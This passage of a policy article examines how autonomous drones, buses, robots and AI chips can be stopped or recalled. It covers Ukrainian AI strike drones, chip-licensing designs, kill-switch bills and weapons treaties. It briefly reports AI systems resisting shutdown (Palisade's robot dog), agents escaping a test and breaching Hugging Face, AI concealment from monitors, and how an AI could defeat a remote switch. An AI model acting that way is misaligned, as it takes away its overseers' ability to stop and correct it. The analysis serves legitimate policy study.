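Each drone still needs its own pilot, who has to stay within the fibre's length of the target. The fibre left lying across a field can also lead the enemy back toward the launch site. For an army that wants to send drones in waves, as Russia did over Zaporizhzhia, these drawbacks may matter more than the weight.

The designs differ most in how long somebody can change their mind:

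| Drone | Who picks the target | When a person can last call it off |
|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled | The pilot | Just before impact, if commands get through |
| Fibre-optic | The pilot | Just before impact, if the cable holds |
| Last-mile guidance | The pilot | At the handover to the AI, or later if the link survives |
| Stored coordinates, no radio | The launch crew | At launch |
| Swedish test drone | AI, within limits people set | Presumably just before impact, while the link is up |
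| Molniya of July 6 | AI, near a place people chose | At launch |

Neither a drone flying to stored coordinates nor the Molniya can be recalled, but only the crew using stored coordinates can say at launch exactly what their drone is supposed to hit.

### Whether to keep a link

Rights groups and the Red Cross oppose AI weapons that work without a human in the loop because, Kramer reports, such weapons leave a robot to interpret the laws of war when deciding what is a legitimate target. OECD's *UN Raises Alarm Over AI-Powered Lethal Drones Causing Civilian Deaths in Ukraine* (2026) reports that after the Zaporizhzhia strike, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, expressed deep concern and there were new calls for an international ban.

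There is also a practical argument for a link. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the Centre for Naval Analyses, told Defense News that a drone without one can base a decision to strike only on the data stored on board, which is a problem when the battlefield changes quickly. The British Army's *Strength in swarms*, an account of a 2026 trial with American and Australian forces, lists keeping humans in control among the trickiest problems with autonomous systems.

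Supporters of drones that work without a link answer that the enemy will attack the link. Andreas Hellander, Scaleout's chief executive, makes this case in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection not assuming more connectivity*, though he also wants machines to coordinate when they can. Kokhanovskyy goes further and wants Ukraine to drop its rule against fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Both men sell drone technology, so their views call for some caution, but the crashes at Borysivka show that the problem they describe is real.

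Kokhanovskyy also says that ten Ukrainian drones in a test cut their own link, searched for targets and struck without human input. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Kyiv hasn't confirmed the test and probably won't. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has acknowledged tests in Crimea of AI that selects targets by itself. Ukraine officially keeps a rule against autonomous targeting, but these accounts suggest the rule may be under pressure.

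Some experts argue that AI should one day be compulsory in weapons. They point out that an artillery shell, like a drone with no antenna, can't be recalled and hits whatever is below it, while a drone with a camera might recognise that the target isn't there. The comparison is fair if the alternative is a shell, but a shell lands within a minute or so, near the point where someone aimed it. A drone can search for much longer and hit something that nobody aimed at. If the alternative is a piloted drone, removing the link also removes a check the army had.

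The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Jamming defeats a drone that depends on its radio link, but a drone can carry a receiver without depending on it. The US Army's kill switch for test drones already works this way. An attack drone with a similar receiver would keep flying through jamming, and its crew could still recall it wherever the signal got through. The receiver would not reveal the drone's position, because it does not transmit.

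Such a receiver would be least reliable near the target, where jamming is strongest, and it would give an enemy one more thing to attack. The crew could use it to call off a strike if a ceasefire began or if they found a mistake in the orders. But they would need pictures from the drone to see that people were sheltering beside the building, and an enemy can jam and locate a radio that sends pictures.

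## Limits that owners can remove, and chips that need a licence to run

The builders of the Molniya left out any means of calling it back, but some makers of civilian machines have tried to keep partial control of what they sell through built-in limits or a permanent connection to each machine. Researchers have proposed a stronger control, in which the machine's computer chip would stop working unless somebody renewed its permission to run.

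### A map of places a drone would not fly

The Chinese drone maker DJI introduced a geofencing system called GEO in 2013. As Fortune (2015) described it, the drone compared its satellite position with a map of no-fly zones. By default, it would not take off inside a restricted zone or fly into one. DJI set these boundaries itself, whereas PX4 leaves its geofence to the operator.

The limit took effect without a command from outside, but the map could go out of date. A 2015 update added temporary flight restrictions, such as those over forest fires, and a drone that hadn't received the new data could not apply them. The same update let owners with a verified DJI account unlock some of the zones themselves.

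In January 2025 DJI replaced its US no-fly zones with warnings. The areas now appear as "Enhanced Warning Zones" based on FAA data, according to DJI (2025). A pilot who approaches one gets an alert in the app and decides what to do. DJI had begun the same change in Britain and several EU countries a year earlier.

DJI gave its reasons in a second post that week. A pilot who got instant official approval to fly near an airport still had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to review the request and issue an unlocking licence. This delayed emergency services as well as other pilots. DJI's map also didn't always match the FAA's. DJI also argued that regulators had never made geofencing compulsory in more than ten years, preferring to hold the operator responsible and to require drones to broadcast an ID that works much like a number plate.

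DJI now describes GEO as an educational tool, which suits a system that gives warnings better than one that prevents takeoff. The company also said there was no evidence of increased risk in Europe after the change, but published no figures with that statement.

An owner gets the new maps by connecting the app to the internet and accepting an update. The company had imposed the hard limit voluntarily, so it could withdraw it without asking anyone. The change matters more for a drone flown by an AI than for one with a human pilot, because an alert on a phone has no effect if nobody is looking at it.

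### A bus with a Romanian SIM card

Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested whether the makers of its electric buses could interfere with them. It tested a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL. Fortune (2025) reported that Ruter drove them in underground mines to cut off outside signals.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* says that Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for software updates and diagnostics. The company could reach the system that controls the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card and the mobile network, so in theory it could stop the bus or disable it. The Dutch bus could not receive updates over the air.

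Yutong disputes this. In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says that remote control is technically impossible, that it sends updates only with the operator's approval, and that the updates don't affect the systems that control the vehicle. Ruter's account of what the connection reaches probably deserves more weight, because Ruter examined a bus. But Ruter reported access to the power system and did not report using that access to stop a bus.

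Ruter found the Yutong bus easy to isolate because its critical systems have only one route to the outside world. It chose to build firewalls and delay incoming updates so its staff can inspect them first. Removing the SIM card would end the maker's access altogether, but two Particle.news summaries disagree about whether Ruter did this. *Oslo Probe Finds Remote Access on Chinese E-Buses, Triggering Fixes and Reviews* counts about 850 Yutong buses in Norway and lists removing the cards as an option. *Norway Disables SIM Modules in Chinese E‑Buses After Remote Access Test* says that Ruter did remove them, and that doing so cut off satellite positioning and passenger information on those buses.

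A bus still drives without its SIM card, which is what Ruter needs. But a regulator could not use that connection to halt a fleet of driverless buses if the owner had removed the SIM cards. Ruter's buses have human drivers, but its experts warn that the risk will grow as vehicles become more autonomous. They want new rules before the next generation of buses arrives, because those buses will have systems that are more tightly integrated and harder to isolate.

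### What the holder can take away

DJI's zones could keep a hobbyist who didn't know about a nearby airport from flying into its airspace by mistake. They were much less useful against someone determined to fly there, who had the drone, its software and plenty of time to work around them.

A remote switch like the one Ruter worried about can stop a machine whose holder is careless or doesn't know the switch exists. Once the holder cuts the connection, the machine keeps working and the manufacturer can no longer stop it. Thieves, hostile armies and legitimate owners who distrust the manufacturer all have good reason to do this.

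Both controls are harder for an AI to bypass than for an owner. A model steering a bus can't pull out the SIM card, but it could still defeat the switch if it had permission to change the bus's network settings.

### A permission that the chip checks

A machine with an expiring licence stops when its last permission runs out, so the holder cannot keep it running past that point by cutting the connection. Proposals for AI chips call this offline licensing. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, bases a design on permissions because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

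Petrie (2024) proposed a simpler version a year earlier in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. It would add licensing to some existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip. A regulator would sign each licence with a private key, and the chip would check the signature with the matching public key.

1. When the chip starts up, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware and that the version isn't too old. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so this check protects the key too.
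2. The chip looks in its memory for a licence, a small signed file that gives the chip's identity number, a serial number and an amount of computing.
3. If the signature is valid, the identity number matches and the serial number is higher than any the chip has used before, the chip accepts the licence. It records the serial number and adds the amount of computing to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works.
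5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. Without one, it asks for more and does no further computing.

The example licence in the 2024 design allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A chip that ticks a billion times a second would use these up in about 11.6 days of continuous running. That is a reasonable interval in a data centre, where chips work day and night.

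A drone that flies for an hour a day would take about nine months to use the same allowance. The 2024 design prevents this crudely, because the chip loses the rest of its licence when switched off. The drone would therefore need a new licence for every flight, although it could store several in memory.

Designers can limit a licence in other ways, and each causes a different problem for a machine that works out of contact:

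| Limit | Advantage | Problem out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| An expiry date | The licence ends on a known day, even if the machine sits in storage | The machine needs a clock that its holder can't set back |
| An amount of computing | The machine doesn't need to know the date | A machine that is rarely on can keep its permission for months |
| A new request at every start | Nobody can save up old licences | After a restart, the machine can't work until someone brings an answer |

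In Petrie's 2025 design, each licence covers a set amount of computing, and the chip must request a new one every time it starts. The chip generates random numbers and sends them to whoever issues the licences. A licence is valid only for those numbers, so nobody can prepare one in advance or use it twice. In a data centre this takes a short exchange of messages. But a robot in a mine might restart because its watchdog detected frozen software, and its AI would then stay off until someone carried the new numbers out and brought a licence back.

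The request is about 10 kilobytes, so a memory stick could carry it. The published proposals generally allow for renewal by hand. In the 2024 design, the owner of isolated chips could email the chips' identity numbers to the regulator, and the 2025 design suggests carrying licences on storage devices if the network fails. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also describes delivery on physical media and manual renewal.

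A machine that carries several licences can work alone for longer, but a regulator who wants it to stop also has to wait longer. If the regulator refuses to renew when the machine has ten unused licences, the machine can keep running until it has used all ten. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

### When the licence runs out in mid-air

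Halting a chip is safe in a data centre, but a robot also has to reach a safe state. If a drone's AI chip halts for lack of a licence, PX4's existing response to losing the AI computer's signal could bring the drone to a safe state, as long as the flight controller runs on a separate chip that doesn't need a licence.

Some proposals slow the chip down instead of halting it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for either response. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an expired licence cuts a chip to 1 percent of its performance. That would make a data-centre chip nearly worthless without harming anyone. But slowing a drone's AI pilot this much is more dangerous than stopping it, because a drone that normally analyses 30 camera images a second would manage one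 every 3.3 seconds, and at 15 metres per second it would travel 50 metres between images.

Designers would therefore want a robot to check that its remaining allowance covers the planned job before setting out. If a survey takes 40 minutes and the licence covers 30, the drone should stay on the ground. In flight, it could treat the allowance like battery charge and turn for home while it still had enough for the trip.

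### Designs for data centres

Most of this work concerns the large chips that train and run AI models in data centres. Petrie's 2024 report uses one of these, Nvidia's H100, as its example because public documents suggest that the chip already has the necessary security features. The 2025 design is for new AI accelerators, and its cost estimate is also based on the H100. No published design appears to cover the small computers that robots and drones carry.

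*Resourced Authority* (2026) comes closer in principle, because it concerns AI agents already in use. People sign a licence with a budget and an expiry date, and the chip or firmware enforces it locally. A fixed maximum in the hardware limits what any licence can grant. The proposal also requires that nothing the AI does while running depend on contacting the people who issue the licences, as an offline robot would need.

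Some of the parts could carry over to robots. PX4's bootloader, for example, already checks signatures at start-up. The 2025 design would be harder to adapt. It spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each of which must have a valid licence before it performs some essential task, such as routing data. A block needs up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need up to 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. On a robot chip with a tenth as many transistors, they would take up to 5 percent. The designer could use 1,000 blocks instead, but the chip would have less of the redundancy that is supposed to protect it.

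Petrie's 2025 design aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. If unlocking each chip takes a specialist a week, unlocking 10,000 takes about 190 years of work, but a robot's owner has to unlock only one. A protection that is strong enough for a data centre may therefore be too weak for a single robot, even if the two chips are equally hard to alter.

Ansari reviewed twenty hardware mechanisms for governing AI and argues that they should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, because no chip can be completely tamper-proof. This works if inspectors can examine the hardware. A company that rents out robots could check the robots' seals at every service, but nobody can inspect a drone that an enemy army has bought through a middleman.

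Licensing is also far from ready. Ansari grades built-in off-switches as needing research and development, meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. The review cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls fully, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. If chip makers began now, that would happen between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware version could be ready within a year, but it would be easier to defeat physically. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) judges that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, and warns that fixing a flaw could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

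*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) points out that most of these proposals also guard against people who shouldn't have the chip, not against the AI model running on it. The basic scheme should still work against an AI, because it can't sign its own licence without the private key. But a licence doesn't stop an AI from misbehaving while the licence is valid. The paper proposes a chip that normally runs at full speed and slows down only when needed.

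### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia, which makes both the H100 and the Jetson, opposes any built-in switch. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a hard-coded control creates a single point of failure. If hackers learned to use it, they could shut down every machine with the chip. The company lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the products that contain its processors.

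Nvidia compares the idea to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the government a way to obtain the keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and Nvidia says the existence of government access was enough to undermine users' trust. The company accepts optional software that customers control, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature. It likens buying a chip with a built-in switch to buying a car "where the dealership keeps a remote control for the parking brake".

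The main proposals are not secret, which answers part of this objection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting an AI chip and a small supervising processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. It says the devices would have to be fully open source and open to audit so that rival governments could trust them. Owners would know about the control before buying the chip, though a law might require them to accept it.

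In Petrie's 2025 design, someone would have to defeat most of a chip's thousands of blocks to use it without permission, and the chip could contain several kinds of block in case one kind has a flaw. Petrie suggests protecting the signing key by requiring several independent organisations to approve each licence and by using different keys for different batches of chips.

The comparison with Clipper is only partly fair. Anyone who obtained a Clipper user's keys could read that user's private messages, whereas a stolen licensing key would let its holder run chips without permission but would not reveal anyone's data. The greater danger is the loss of the key or a refusal to use it. If every copy were lost, all the chips that depended on it would eventually stop permanently, so Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places. A government that controlled the key could also refuse renewals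 to a country it was in dispute with. Ansari considers this political objection harder to overcome than the technical ones.

Nvidia's list of products raises another difficulty, because a halt that is harmless for a chatbot could be dangerous in a radar system. A halt can also be dangerous for a submarine. Autosub2 was lost under the ice, and its own abort system may have trapped it there. Hardware licensing is therefore easiest to justify for chips whose sudden shutdown would only waste money. A robot's designers would first need to give it a safe state that works without the licensed chip.

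### Jetson modules after the sale

Nvidia's small Jetson computers have no licensing scheme of this sort, and they have been found in weapons as well as research robots. One was in the AI-guided Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine's military intelligence agency also reported finding a Jetson Orin module in the wreckage of an S-71M, a Russian cruise missile with a 250 kg warhead. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*, markings on the module showed it had been packaged in October 2025, long after the West restricted such trade with Russia.

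Nvidia replied that it sells Jetson Orin modules to students, developers and startups, that they are not available in Russia, and that it did not design them for military use. Many resellers offer used modules. The company said it "cannot track products after they are sold", but would act against any customer that broke US export rules. It had earlier told Tom's Hardware that it would cut off any distributor that broke those rules.

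Nvidia offers a software service that shows customers where their data-centre chips are, but it has no kill switch, according to Wccftech. The service needs a network connection, which an attack drone may not have. It would also be little use for tracking a module that has passed through three resellers, unless the last owner agreed to run the software.

US export controls have mostly covered the larger chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia's Jetson Robotics Chips* (November 30, 2026) reported that US officials were considering tighter rules for Jetson processors. They had not decided which models, if any, to cover, but the Nano and the Orin were possibilities. The article names no official. It says robot makers who gave up Jetson would have to revise and retest their software, and that Chinese alternatives may perform less well.

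An export rule could make new modules scarcer and more expensive for a foreign army. It would not stop modules already built into drones from working, and would have little direct effect on used ones already abroad. It would also affect the students and startups who buy most openly, because sellers can refuse them more easily than they can refuse a smuggler who gives a false address.

### The Senate hearing and the Chip Security Act

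Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but he maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee is continuing its inquiry and has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17. The chairman, Tim Scott, said in his opening statement that he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

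The hearing was about advanced AI chips reaching China, and the committee's notice did not list the Jetson proposal. A Commerce Department rule from November has a similar focus, restricting sales of AI chips to third-party data centres abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced AI chips with a way to verify whether someone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). By November, lawmakers were negotiating its inclusion in the annual defence bill, with the final text due in December. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes similar requirements in a proposed amendment to the Senate's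 version. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott backed a group of bills on chip sales to China that members of his committee want in the defence package. As of early December, the Chip Security Act had not become law.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

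The bill would allow several methods, including inspections, statements from the companies that hold the chips, and location signals. Ansari describes how a location check can work without satellite positioning. A server at a known place sends the chip a question and times the signed answer. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so if the answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the question was sent, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

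The Chip Security Act, a bill about finding chips, could help to locate a smuggled chip in a data centre, but a drone with no antenna can't answer a server's location check. The server would receive nothing, just as it would from a chip that was switched off or in storage. A regulator could treat the missing reply as a reason to refuse the next licence, but the bill wouldn't make chips stop working.

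## Laws for weapons and machines out of their controller's reach

Governments made laws for weapons that nobody could call back long before anyone proposed licences for chips. Both navies laid mines in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and some broke loose and kept sinking boats after the war. In 1907 governments at The Hague agreed a convention on automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them.

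### One hour for a drifting mine

The convention forbids unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. This is a lost-link rule in a treaty. The mine needs only a timer, so the rule works even when nobody knows where the mine is. In a current of 2 knots (3.7 km/h), the mine would drift less than 4 km before becoming harmless.

Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must do so once they miss their targets. Simple mechanical parts can detect that an hour has passed or a cable has gone slack, without having to recognise a ship.

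The convention left large gaps. It set no limit on how long an anchored mine could stay armed while it remained in place. Countries that did not yet have mines of the required kind only had to convert theirs as soon as possible, and the rules applied only in wars where every country fighting had joined the convention.

### Thirty days, then 120

In 1996 governments amended the mines protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, and gave some land mines numerical limits. The limits apply to anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or fires from artillery:

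- No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

A mine self-deactivates when it permanently runs out of something it needs, such as battery charge. It can then no longer go off as designed, but it still contains explosives. If an army scatters 10,000 mines, the protocol allows up to 1,000 to be intact after 30 days, but no more than ten to work after 120. If the first mechanism leaves 1,000 intact, the backup has to work on at least 99 percent of them.

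A manufacturer can test a mine against these figures more easily than against a word like "harmless". But to show with 95 percent confidence that no more than 1 mine in 1,000 still works, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same limits, unless they are inside a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor. The protocol therefore allows human supervision in place of a timer. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, it requires self-destruction or a similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible". The 1997 Ottawa treaty is stricter and bans its members from using any anti-personnel mines, even ones that destroy themselves.

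The protocol's limits don't apply to attack drones like the Molniya. The protocol defines a mine as a munition that is placed under, on or near the ground or another surface and explodes when a person or vehicle comes close. A drone that flies off to find a target doesn't fit that definition, although its launch crew may have no more control over it than soldiers have over a scattered mine.

### When a US weapon loses its operator

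The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, from autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated them.

Under the 2012 text, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle has lost or unreliable communications, it must not start choosing targets that an authorised operator hasn't already selected. The rule doesn't require it to stop. In the Ukrainian attack at Borysivka, the pilot chose the building before the AI took over. The rule would allow a US drone of that kind to complete the attack even if it lost its link after the handover.

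The Molniya would count as an autonomous weapon because its software picked the object to hit. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but most need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review if the military need is urgent.

The directive also requires testing to show that a weapon can complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A drone without a working receiver can't get that input, so it would have to end the attack. The directive doesn't specify what the drone should do next. It could fly home, land or destroy itself, and the best choice depends on where it is and what it carries.

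The US military sets this rule for itself. It gives a commander good reason to set limits before launch, but it doesn't bind other armies, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

### What negotiators in Geneva have drafted

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the same UN convention that contains the mines protocol. They work from a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revises between meetings. Drafts have listed measures that could limit a weapon, including self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation (making the weapon unusable without blowing it up), as well as restrictions on its targets, the area it covers and how long it operates.

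A drone that self-destructs over a city may kill the people below, whereas one that deactivates its warhead and then falls is much less dangerous. A treaty that accepted any of these three measures would leave the choice to the army that bought the drone.

The negotiators decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. The rolling text doesn't bind anyone, and even a finished protocol would bind only the countries that joined it. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a timer in a drone's software is much harder to see from outside than a fence around a minefield.

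### A European machine that may not work unsupervised

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, has a stricter rule for civil machines. It covers autonomous mobile machinery such as warehouse robots and driverless tractors. It doesn't cover weapons or most road vehicles, and drones mostly come under aviation law.

The regulation defines supervision as remote and occasional. The supervisor receives information and alerts from the machine and can give it a few orders, such as to stop, start or move to a safe position, but doesn't steer it. Where a supervisory function is relevant, the machine must not be able to operate while the function is inactive.

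Boston Dynamics' Spot can keep operating without check-ins, but a tractor that needs a supervisory function under the regulation could not simply keep ploughing after its supervisor's connection failed.

The rule still allows an AI model to run on board. A farm can use a local radio link between the tractor and a tablet in the farmhouse, with no internet connection, but the machine can't keep working out of range of that link. The words "where relevant" give manufacturers some room to argue that a particular machine doesn't need remote supervision. The regulation also doesn't set how many seconds without a signal make the function inactive, so designers still have to balance a quick stop against false alarms, as Athena's did.

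The regulation requires machines that someone drives by remote control to stop automatically if they receive no confirming signal within a set time, which is closer to a plain heartbeat rule.

Manufacturers must protect safety-related software against accidental and deliberate changes, and the machine must keep evidence of interference. A person who substantially modifies a machine in a way that creates new risks can take on the manufacturer's legal duties. These rules discourage owners from removing the stop, but they don't make removal impossible.

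### The stop button in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A robot with a button on its arm would easily meet this requirement, but it is less clear how the requirement applies once nobody can reach the button. The Act doesn't say that the robot must stop by itself when its overseer loses contact, so the Machinery Regulation is more useful for a machine out of reach.

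The Act also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to suspend it when they have reason to think it presents a risk. Perez points out that the Act doesn't specify who may order a suspension, what evidence they need or when the system may start again.

The EU AI Act excludes AI used only for military purposes. As passed in 2024, its high-risk rules were to apply to AI in products such as machinery from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2, 2028 at the latest.

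### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

US law has no general equivalent of the AI Act's stop clause. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want a similar rule for the most powerful AI systems. A draft dated July 13, 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut these systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

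The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill only if it meets three conditions:

1. It operates such a system, or another system that incorporates it.
2. It makes the technology available to others through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or "other similar mechanism".
3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

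An AI model on an offline robot can fall outside the bill at each step. A model small enough for a robot may cost far less than $100 million to develop. But developers often train small models on the outputs of a large one, and the bill doesn't specify whether the large model's cost also counts.

The second condition is also hard to apply to a customer who downloads a model or buys a robot that contains one. A court might count a download as a "similar mechanism", but in the bill's two examples, an interface and a hosted service, the model stays with the provider.

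The third condition excludes almost every robot maker and new products from large companies. If a model went on sale in January 2027 and earned $600 million that year, its developer would not meet the condition until January 2028.

| Arrangement | Would the bill cover it? | What could a shutdown order achieve? |
|---|---|---|
| A robot sends pictures to a large company's hosted model | Yes, if the model and company meet the thresholds | The company cuts off the model, and the robot falls back on its own rules |
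| A large company supplies a model that runs on the robot | Unclear | The company stops supplying copies and updates, but existing robots keep working |
| An owner downloads an open-weight model | Not the owner; the developer only if it meets all three conditions | The developer stops its hosted version, but the owner's copy keeps working |
| A small company trains a model for its own robots | No | Nothing |
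| An army puts its own model on a drone | No, because it doesn't sell access to the model | Nothing |

The department could close some of these gaps by updating the bill's definitions of covered companies and systems, which it must do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. In each update, it must consider how a developer makes a model's weights available, so it could try to cover companies that publish weights or sell them inside robots. The department could then send orders to those companies, but this would not give them a way to reach the robots.

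### What an order could do to a robot already sold

A company covered by the bill must be able to "stop inference" of its technology, which means stopping the model from producing outputs. The bill doesn't specify whether this includes copies that customers hold. If the requirement covers only the company's own servers, the company can comply while robots running customers' copies keep working.

If the duty covers every copy, a company could meet it only by building a stop into each robot before selling it, such as an expiring licence, or by not selling models for offline use. This second reading would make the bill much more useful for robots, but it would be surprising for Congress to impose such a large change on manufacturers without mentioning them.

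The department could issue an emergency order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
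- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The first kind has no minimum level of harm, so a warehouse robot that blocked its own shutdown, as Palisade's robot dog sometimes did, could count even if nobody was hurt. Palisade's experiment would not count, because the bill excludes structured testing. The Zaporizhzhia strike killed three people and the drone's operators meant it to hit something, so it would not meet the second test either.

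The bill's sponsors linked the bill to a recent incident that it may not cover. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill "addresses the problems" behind that incident. But *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the breach began inside a structured test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

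After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell its users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. For offline robots, the notice to users may be the most useful of these steps, because an owner who receives it can press the robot's emergency stop. But the bill doesn't require the owner to do so, and the company may be unable to contact someone who bought a robot second-hand.

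The department would then use an audit, system records or an inspection to check whether the company had complied. Inspectors can see whether the servers in a data centre have stopped running the model, but to check offline robots they would have to find each machine or trust its owner.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a kill switch, and notes that this may not be the developer. For a robot without a connection, it is usually the person who has the robot, so an order addressed to the developer would go to the wrong party, however quickly the developer obeyed it.

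The bill's timetable also suits hosted services better than machines in motion. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but the Army's lost Shadow drone flew for only about eight hours. A company that objected to an order could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A request to reconsider would not suspend the order, so a company couldn't use it to delay a shutdown.

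The fines are large enough to influence a company that can comply. They go up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company that earns $500 million a year from a model takes in about $1.4 million a day from it, so the higher fine would be roughly 15 times that daily revenue. Neither fine would apply to the owner of a single robot.

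### Slowing down, switching over and stopping safely

The bill lets the department require milder measures than a full shutdown. A company might limit how fast a model runs, disable one of its capabilities, or switch systems that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. Feldgoise and colleagues likewise advise officials to look for the least disruptive measure that will end the incident.

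Slowing the model down is usually milder than stopping it for a chatbot, but not for a drone in flight. The same problem applies to chip licences that throttle a chip instead of halting it. Switching to a backup is more promising, but the backup must already be on the machine, and the bill doesn't require anyone to install one.

The draft also doesn't mention a safe state. The department would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, which might protect a hospital or power grid that depended on a hosted model. The draft has no similar provision for a humanoid robot on a staircase or a submarine under ice. If a robot depended on a hosted model for balance, a company could comply fully with an order and make the robot fall on someone.

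### Where the bill stands

Lieu introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. The outlet's description of the introduced bill gives the same thresholds and fines as the July 13 draft.

On November 18, House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House. He wants Congress to pass the bill in the "lame-duck" session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If it doesn't pass by then, it expires and someone will have to introduce it again. Lieu will have more influence over the House's agenda in the new Congress, because Democrats will control the chamber.

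### California's order and what came of it

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on AI safety on September 18, 2026. The order asked experts to consider a "kill switch" but didn't require one, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* explains. A few days later Newsom named four advisers, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) listed an emergency shutoff for frontier models among the proposals they would consider.

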